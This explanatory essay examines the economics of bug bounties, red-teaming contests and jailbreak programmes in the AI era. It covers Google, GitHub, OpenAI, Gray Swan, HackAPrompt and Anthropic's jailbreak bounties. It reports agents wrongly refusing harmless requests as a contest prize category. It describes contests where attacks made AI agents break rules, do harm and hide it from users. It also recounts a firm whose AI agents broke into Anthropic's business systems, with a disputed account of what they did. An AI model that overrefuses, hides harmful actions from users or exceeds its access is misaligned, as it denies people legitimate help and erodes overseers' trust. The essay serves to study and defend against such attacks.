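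Testers can still report ways to tamper with how Google's open-source code is built and distributed, and some flaws that affect Google Cloud still qualify under a separate bounty. Some coverage, however, gave the impression that Google's whole open-source bounty programme had closed. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, writes that Google suspended it, as Intel had suspended a bounty that paid up to $150,000.

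Google first tried a milder remedy. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, the company warned in March about two kinds of bad report. Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others described real coding mistakes that an attacker could never reach or that hardly mattered. The second kind probably takes more work to reject, because the engineer finds the mistake where the report puts it and then has to trace whether anyone could exploit it. Google began to demand stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws, but within seven months it froze product reports.

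A freeze also keeps out valid reports. Google can do without them more easily than curl could, since it has its own AI tools. Keverenge reports that one of them, PageBreak, has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in Google's web applications. That is more than half as many as outsiders reported, across all types, to Google's main bounty in 2023 and 2024, though many of the flaws outsiders found were probably more serious.

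### What it costs to find a flaw with AI

A tester who uses AI has to pay for the runs that find nothing as well as the one that succeeds:

model cost per paid finding = cost of one run ÷ share of runs that lead to a reward

In an illustrative case where a run costs $20 and 2% of runs lead to a reward, each paid finding costs $1,000 in model use. The tester loses $500 on a $500 reward and makes $1,000 on a $2,000 one, before counting the hours worked. If half of those findings are instead rejected as duplicates, the cost per paid finding doubles to $2,000 and the profit on the larger reward disappears. The share of runs that succeed therefore matters as much as the price of the model.

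The highest recent payment went to the security company XBOW. Google paid it a record $250,000 in October 2026 for an exploit that broke through all of Chrome's layers of protection (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). XBOW's researchers built the exploit in six days with an OpenAI model.

If five people worked 12 hours a day for those six days, they earned about $690 an hour before model costs, far more than any average in Anthropic's jailbreak bounties. But the six days cover only the attempt that worked. If model use cost $20,000 and the five researchers earned the median analyst's wage, each attempt would cost about $42,000, and XBOW would break even if about one in six succeeded. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this work pays well on average without knowing how often such attempts fail.

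XBOW could also have looked for a higher bidder, since Crowdfense's list price for an exploit that takes over a desktop computer through Chrome is six times what Google paid.

Automation also makes it cheaper to test a model's safeguards, but experts still have to judge whether the answers are dangerous.

A company that has the same tools as its testers has less reason to pay for flaws that those tools find easily. For example, a company might be able to find a flaw itself for $300. If checking each report costs $100 and half of the reports are valid, the company spends $200 on checking for each valid report, so it saves money only if the reward is below $100. It may pay more to learn of the flaw before a criminal does. The most it would make sense to pay is much higher for a flaw that its own tools would miss.

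### Easy flaws and hard ones

Google's changes to its Chrome rewards in 2026 partly fit this reasoning. It cut the rewards in May. SecurityWeek reported that Google still expected its total bounty spending to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025, so the company was planning to buy more flaws at a lower price each.

On 13 October Google reversed part of the cut, raising the base reward for memory corruption, a common kind of flaw in browsers, from $500 to $2,000. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that some flaws in Chrome's more sensitive components now earn $4,000 and that the most serious can earn up to $20,000. According to *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026), the aim is to focus on complex memory flaws.

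Google may have found that $500 was too little to attract the reports it wanted. If so, AI tools had not made these flaws as easy to find as the May rewards implied. But Google could also have planned to adjust the rewards once it saw how testers responded.

Small changes in the base reward matter to Google partly because Chrome has so many flaws. In October, Google released a version of Chrome that fixed 353 vulnerabilities, 288 of them memory flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*). If outsiders had reported all 288 and each report had earned the base reward, Google would have paid $144,000 at the old rate and $576,000 at the new one. Google must have paid a different amount, because its own engineers and tools find some of the flaws and some reports earn more than the base.

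Google has raised its offers for the hardest findings. In November it introduced a $250,000 reward for flaws in the design of its cloud that give an attacker full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*), 125 times the base reward for memory corruption in Chrome. It also offers up to $1.5 million for exploits that defeat the security chip in its Pixel phones without any action by the owner (Help Net Security, *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*). OpenAI's larger security rewards fit the same pattern, with a much higher ceiling for exceptional flaws.

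Clear writing has lost some of its value too. Google told testers that AI had made long, detailed reports easier to produce, and that its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes. It pays extra for a proposed patch rather than for a clear write-up. OpenAI's quality bonus still makes sense because it also rewards a reliable proof of concept.

### More people finding the same flaw

Testers who run similar models on the same code will often find the same flaws. Stenberg says curl now easily receives very detailed duplicate reports, of a sort that people writing by hand would not produce. Expert teams can also duplicate each other's findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, an account of a campaign to repair open-source software, describes how the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Another firm, Wiz, had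 independently found the same flaw and a second one.

Duplicates can cut a tester's expected income sharply even if the tool works just as well. Suppose a tool has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, and the first person to report it earns $2,000. A tester who is the only user can expect $1,200. If ten testers run the tool independently and each is equally likely to be first, at least one will almost certainly find the flaw, but each can expect only about $200. The company is better off because it is more likely to learn about the flaw for the same reward, though it also has to check about six reports of it.

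Neither Stenberg's account nor the PHP case includes a count of duplicate reports, so the evidence that duplicates are rising is weaker than the evidence on the volume of reports. If duplicates are rising, secret flaws should also become less valuable to brokers and criminals, because someone else is more likely to report them.

### GitHub's two tiers

Earlier in 2026, GitHub responded to the flood of reports by requiring a working proof of concept and offering merchandise instead of cash for reports that led to a fix but showed no significant security risk. It welcomed AI tools as long as testers checked the results. It also told testers that it generally wouldn't treat prompt injection as its responsibility if the user had chosen to give the AI tool the malicious content, which rules out one of the easier flaws to report in an AI product.

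For reports from 27 July onwards, GitHub (2026) set fixed rewards in its public bounty and much higher ones in a permanent invitation-only tier. It had previously paid $20,000 to more than $30,000 for critical flaws. The Hacker News calculates in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that public rewards fell by at least half at every severity level.

Testers can qualify for the upper tier with enough findings at any one level. The last column of the table shows how much less those findings earn at public rates than they would in the upper tier.

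| Severity | Public reward | Upper-tier reward | Findings needed to qualify | Difference in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $5,250 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $22,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $30,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 | $20,000 or more |

GitHub therefore pays a newcomer who finds a critical flaw at most a third of what it would pay an established tester. The newcomer also gets a place in the upper tier, but that is worth little to someone who never finds another flaw.

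GitHub told testers that they would earn more by submitting better reports, not more reports. Its entry rule partly undermines this, because seven low-severity findings earn only $1,750 at public rates but give access to rewards of $30,000. A tester with a good AI tool therefore has a reason to collect small flaws. Some of these flaws may now earn merchandise instead of counting as low-severity findings, which would make it harder to qualify this way.

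GitHub also limits people without a good record on HackerOne to a small number of reports, up to four at first. If a newcomer's reports are valid 15.5% of the time, the confirmed share at curl, four reports have only a 49% chance of including at least one valid report. If the newcomer checks the work well enough to be right half the time, the chance is 94%. One valid report may not be enough to lift the limit, but the rule favours careful people over those who send whatever a model produces. It also makes little work for GitHub, which has to read at most four bad reports from each new account.

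AI tools help newcomers find flaws, but rules like these make it harder for them to get paid well. Other programmes have closed to everyone for now, including the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had financed curl's rewards. It paused new reports in 2026 because of the surge in AI-assisted research. Microsoft's record payout, however, went to 63% more testers than the year before, so at least one large company was still paying many new people.

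### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the firm months earlier. The agents exploited weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal Slack messages.

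Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations with Claude, model weights or code for its AI systems. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours exclude most of the time Cathedral spent searching, just as a winning jailbreaker's 30 hours exclude the time spent by everyone who failed.

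Cathedral ran the agents under Anthropic's bug bounty, and the two companies disagree about whether it followed the rules. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), summarises both sides' positions as reported by *The Washington Post*. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the rules, not accurately disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating what the find meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

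Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the logs. It matters to other testers because they can lose their safe harbour if they break the rules, and even if they follow them, it may not protect them from legal action by the makers of the commercial software. Agents add to the risk because they can take many steps before anyone reviews them, and the tester has to account for every step. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

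Cathedral hardly needed a bounty. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company had raised $160 million, was valued by investors at $1.4 billion and had contracts with at least three federal agencies. Even OpenAI's new maximum reward of about $172,000 would be roughly 0.1% of what Cathedral had raised, and publicity could easily be worth more to the company than the reward.

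On 2 November, a week after the newspaper published the Anthropic story, OpenAI named Cathedral as a partner in its next internal security sprint, a concentrated search for weaknesses in its own systems. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's teams, and Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, endorsed the plan in the announcement. The two firms may well have been negotiating before the story appeared, so OpenAI did not necessarily choose Cathedral because of it.

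## Paying for time as well as for results

A company that arranges a security sprint, as OpenAI has with Cathedral, gets a period of searching whether or not anyone finds a flaw. A bounty pays only for flaws, so a tester who finds none is not paid for the work. If the company pays by the hour instead, it also pays for searches that find nothing, and the tester has less reason to search hard.

Economists treat both as versions of one contract:

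pay = fixed sum + bonus × valid findings

A bounty pays testers only when they find a flaw. Suppose 100 testers each have a 5% chance of finding one that earns $10,000. Each can expect $500 on average, but about 95 of them will earn nothing. The company could give everyone $500 for the same total, and it can bear the risk more easily than they can, because luck largely evens out over 100 people. But a tester whose pay is guaranteed, with no bonus for finding a flaw, as in an hourly contract, could run a scanner for an hour and report that the product looked sound. The company could hardly tell this from an honest week's work that found nothing.

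In the standard economic model, the fixed sum should be larger when results depend more on luck and when testers are less able to go unpaid. The bonus should be larger when extra effort makes a finding much more likely. A company that can watch the work can rely less on bonuses. AI companies see every query that testers send to their models, so they can watch a jailbreaker more closely than they can watch someone studying a website's code at home.

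### Grants and free access

Since 2015, Google has offered testers of ordinary software fixed pay as well as rewards for the flaws they find. Its own security work and its bounties had made bugs harder to find, and Google (2015) worried that testers would get discouraged when they put in time and found little. It therefore began offering research grants, which it pays before a tester reports anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Adds Research Grants to Bug Bounty Program*, the grants carry no conditions, and a tester who finds a flaw still earns the normal reward.

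Google's *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules* set grants at $500 to $3,133.70 each. At the median American security analyst's wage, that pays for 8 to 50 hours of work. In 2018, Google expected to offer each tester in the scheme three to six grants a year, worth roughly $1,500 to $18,800 in total.

Google limits the risk of paying for no work by accepting applications only from people who have already reported to its bounty and having a panel review them. Testers who hope for another grant in a few months also have a reason to do the work. The eligibility rule makes grants a poor way to find new talent, and there is little evidence on how many flaws grant recipients find.

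OpenAI's grants fund research projects more than searches for flaws in its products. In the first two years of its Cybersecurity Grant Program, OpenAI reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28, fewer than 3%. In March 2025 it added microgrants, paid in credits for using its models. The credits cost OpenAI only what it takes to run the models, but testers can't use them to cover living expenses.

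Credits also attract people who want the model for something other than testing. Cunningham and colleagues explain that Anthropic gave testers credits in its earlier jailbreak bounties, but later replaced them with access to a designated copy of the model that uses no credits, partly to prevent misuse of its platform. They don't describe the misuse or say how common it was. But when they counted testing queries, they left out everyone whose queries the safeguards had blocked 5% of the time or less, because those people might have joined for other purposes. Someone using Claude to write software, for example, almost never triggers the safeguards that an attacker triggers often.

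The 5% rule affected only the researchers' statistics, not who could take part or earn a reward. Making it a condition for payment would be risky, because a very skilled tester might set off the safeguards less often than a clumsy one.

### Contracts and live events

OpenAI also uses a security firm, SpecterOps, to run continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. The announcement gives no price, but wages allow a rough estimate. Two people working for four weeks at the median analyst's wage would cost about $20,000, and a firm would charge more to cover its overheads. If they found two serious flaws, each would cost at least $10,000. The company would owe the full fee even if they found nothing, though it would know what they had tried.

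By June 2025, Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security startup that tests models for AI companies, had hired more than ten contestants from its contests as contractors (Gray Swan, 2025). The company also runs private tests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

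Live hacking events put more of the risk on testers, who may prepare for weeks before they arrive. The 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin drew a record number of submissions, and Trend Micro had to be selective, so some testers probably prepared but never got a chance to win. Contestants attempted ten of the 13 AI products on offer, so the companies behind the other three learned little about those products' security from the event.

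At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, prizes have been much smaller. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33 Prizes* lists four $250 awards for quality and creativity. Gray Swan avoided rewarding speed because contestants needed stickers to get access, so some would start later than others. The organisers of a 2024 event at DEF CON defined their target unusually clearly. They wanted flaws missing from the model card, the document that describes what a model should do, according to a winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before submitting a weakness, testers could therefore check whether the developer had already admitted it.

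### Prize competitions

A prize competition fixes the total payout in advance, and testers compete for shares of it. The first HackAPrompt contest, in 2023, offered $37,500 in prizes, only $16,500 of it in cash, for getting language models to ignore their instructions. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, report that over 2,800 people took part, in teams of up to four. The winning team received $5,000 in cash and $7,000 in sponsors' credits. The next four teams received $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $500 in cash, plus credits, and a separate $2,000 prize rewarded attacks on one model.

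OpenAI sponsored the 2025 sequel, which offered more than $100,000, according to Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*. One track, on chemical, biological and similar weapons, had $50,000 in prizes. Learn Prompting, which runs the contest, split this into $15,000 shared among all successful jailbreaks, $20,000 for the shortest ones and $15,000 for the funniest, strangest or most unusual. A bounty that paid by severity would not reward a jailbreak for being funny, but unusual attacks can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test.

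Microsoft concentrated the prize money much more heavily on the top teams in its prompt injection contest. According to *Announcing the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024), the top four teams split $10,000, with $4,000 for the winner and $1,000 for fourth place. A team that came fifth earned no cash, however many attacks it found.

Gray Swan's month-long contest in March and April 2025 divided its money more widely. Contestants attacked 22 AI agents, trying to make them break their rules in 44 ways. Each successful attack counted as a "break", but a contestant could score only once for each agent and type of behaviour. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists how it split the $171,800:

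| What the money rewarded | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the rankings by number of breaks | $86,000 | 50% |
| Each break, from a shared pool | $45,000 | 26% |
| Being first to break an agent in every way set that week | $25,800 | 15% |
| Finding harmless requests that agents wrongly refused | $10,000 | 6% |
| A newcomer's first break | $5,000 | 3% |

The shared pool sets a price per break without anyone having to guess the difficulty beforehand. In a different Gray Swan contest, each model had a $3,000 pool. Gray Swan's running totals showed 1,723 breaks of one model, at $1.74 each, and 1,312 of another, at $2.29 each. Each break pays more when a model is harder to break, but testers don't know the price while they are working, and it falls whenever someone else succeeds.

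Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 of the almost 2,000 people in the 2025 agent contest won cash. The top ten received about $53,700 between them, or 31% of the money. The top five all finished with 924 breaks, but their winnings ranged from $3,659 to $9,262 because speed broke ties and some won more of the other prizes. Anyone who earned less than $100 had to carry it over to a later contest, so a casual participant could find several flaws and not be paid at the end of the contest.

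The table compares the contests for which researchers have published success counts.

| Contest | Prizes | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prize money per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | $37,500 | 2,800 | 602,000 | 78,000 | $0.48 |
| Gray Swan, agents, early 2025 | $171,800 | 2,000 | 1,800,000 | 62,000 | $2.77 |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | 272,000 | 8,648 | $4.63 |

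The figures for the agent contest come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and those for the prompt injection contest come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The price per success rose partly because the tasks got harder. In the late 2025 contest, for example, an attack had to make the agent do harm and hide this from the user.

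Gray Swan's prizes have grown since its first contest in 2024, which offered $40,000 and drew 631 people. In October 2026 it opened a three-week contest on prompt injection with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the contest a public bug bounty against production agents, so contests and bounties are becoming harder to tell apart.

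### Splitting Anthropic's $95,000

Anthropic's first jailbreak programme paid testers $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, almost entirely for results. If it had paid $10 an hour from the same budget, hourly pay would have used $47,200 and left $47,800 for successful reports, so each reward would have been about half as large.

The table shows the effect on three testers. The best finder's hours and reward are assumptions, and the other two worked the average 26 hours.

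| Tester | Results only | Hourly pay plus results |
|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing in 26 hours | $0 | $260 |
| Earns the average in 26 hours | $519 | about $520 |
| Best finder, 60 hours | $10,000 | about $5,630 |

Testers who earned less than $20 an hour under the original rules would gain, and those who earned more would lose. The tester who found nothing would still earn far less than a professional wage, but $260 would cover a month's AI subscriptions. The best finder's pay would fall from $167 an hour to $94, which is about the top of AISI's salary scale below its senior leaders. Some people at that level might go elsewhere, and the company needs them most. When Google raised its rewards, the number of its most valuable reports increased much more than the total number, so halving rewards could reduce the most valuable reports most.

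The split also depends on the estimate of hours. Across that estimate's 90% confidence interval, hourly pay would have cost between $32,000 and $74,000. If testers had claimed double the hours they worked, it would have cost $94,400, leaving a total of $600 for all the successful jailbreaks in the programme.

A flat payment of $260 to each of the 183 active testers would cost about the same and remove the reason to inflate hours. But a tester counted as active after 15 queries and three blocked ones, which takes a few minutes. If all 405 people invited had done this for the money, the payments would have totalled $105,300, more than Anthropic spent on the whole programme. The company would need a condition harder to fake, or a cap on the number of payments.

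### When a bonus changes how hard people work

Paying for results motivates testers only if they think more work will produce more results. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Ho and colleagues, who varied the bonuses for people doing small jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Larger bonuses worked when people believed effort would improve the outcome.

Nobody solved HackAPrompt's hardest challenge, which allowed contestants to use only emojis. Schulhoff and colleagues saw fewer attempts at it than at several easier challenges, even though the scoring gave it the most weight. They suggest that people got frustrated because they couldn't make gradual progress.

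Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, so someone who doubled their attempts could reasonably expect to double their successes. Against Anthropic's newest safeguards, by contrast, testers found only one serious weakness. A newcomer may well conclude that another 20 hours would make no difference, and a larger prize would do little to change their mind. Guaranteed pay and rewards for partial progress are more useful there. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic also began giving testers practice questions with the marking criteria, which improved their submissions.

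Small online jobs are very different from weeks of security research, so Ho and colleagues' result may not fully apply here. Google's veteran testers responded to higher rewards despite the luck involved, perhaps because experienced testers expect their effort to succeed even when others think the odds are poor.

### Cost, breadth and independence

Contests seem very cheap per finding, partly because many of the successes are repeats. In the agent contest, people broke all 22 agents in all 44 ways. The prize money comes to $2.77 per break, but $177 for each of the 968 combinations of agent and method. Anthropic's 2024 programme paid about $1,100 per usable report for a much harder task. None of these figures includes the cost of running the models or paying staff to judge the results, which may have been considerable for the contest's 1.8 million attempts.

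Contests also reach the widest range of people. Learn Prompting says half the winners of the first HackAPrompt had no experience in AI testing, cybersecurity or AI at all. Kahn reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. In response, Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates.

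A large pool of testers may matter mostly because it helps a company find a few exceptional people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and tasks. Each of the first four groups came entirely from one person, a different one each time. A company that already knew these four people could have hired them directly, but one that didn't would have had trouble picking them out of 464 strangers.

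Contests can be more independent than bounties because the company doesn't have to judge its own product. In the 2025 agent contest, government experts from Britain and the United States calibrated the automated judge, and British experts heard appeals. Contestants didn't know which company's model they were attacking. They could share their successful attacks 30 days after the event, whereas Anthropic's jailbreak testers need permission to share theirs even after a fix.

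The companies still had some influence. They helped pay for the prizes, and Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models anonymous at their developers' request. Anthropic proposed the late 2025 contest and commented on its design, and employees of several developers co-wrote the resulting paper. A contractor depends even more directly on the client, who sets the scope and decides whether to renew the contract. Google's grants leave testers freer because testers keep the money whatever they report.

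### What a search that finds nothing proves

If a bounty for an ordinary website receives no reports, the owner can't tell whether the site is secure or nobody looked. Google partly solves this problem with grants of a few thousand dollars. It asks grant holders to complete an optional survey afterwards, so that it can learn how hard flaws are to find in different products, even from searches that find none.

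With jailbreaks, the company has the logs and can draw a more exact conclusion. None of the 183 active testers in Anthropic's 2024 programme found a universal jailbreak. If they were a random sample of a larger group, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6% of that group would succeed with similar effort. This is useful evidence, but it is consistent with up to about 16 successes among 1,000 equally capable attackers, and any one of them could publish the method.

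Counting queries instead makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Testers sent 569,000 queries to one of Anthropic's later systems without finding a jailbreak that got full answers to every question. By the same reasoning, the chance of success per query would be below about one in 190,000. Yet experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system. The queries were not independent, because a tester with the wrong idea can try it thousands of times. A failed search by a few well-paid specialists may therefore be stronger evidence than one by hundreds of people who each gave up after a weekend.

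Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers more information than they would normally have and asked companies to switch off extra filters. Successes under those conditions exaggerate the danger to real users, but failures are more reassuring than they would be in a realistic test. NIST, the US standards agency, considers such contests a unique way to assess how AI systems hold up under attack. They can also be used to compare products. In the late 2025 contest, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the most robust model and 8.5% against the weakest, so an attacker needed on average about 200 attempts per success against the first and 12 against the second.

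Failed attacks can also expose faults that nobody was looking for. Sharma and colleagues investigated one report that at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The safeguard had recognised the harmful answer, but a mistake in how Anthropic had installed it let some text through afterwards. Anthropic could fix the mistake without retraining the safeguard.

A company could pay for this kind of evidence by buying a written record of each serious attempt, successful or not. Anthropic already requires participants to document how they developed their attacks and to estimate the hours they spent. If it paid $260 for each record that an expert judged thorough, 100 records would cost $26,000, which is less than its maximum reward for a single universal jailbreak.
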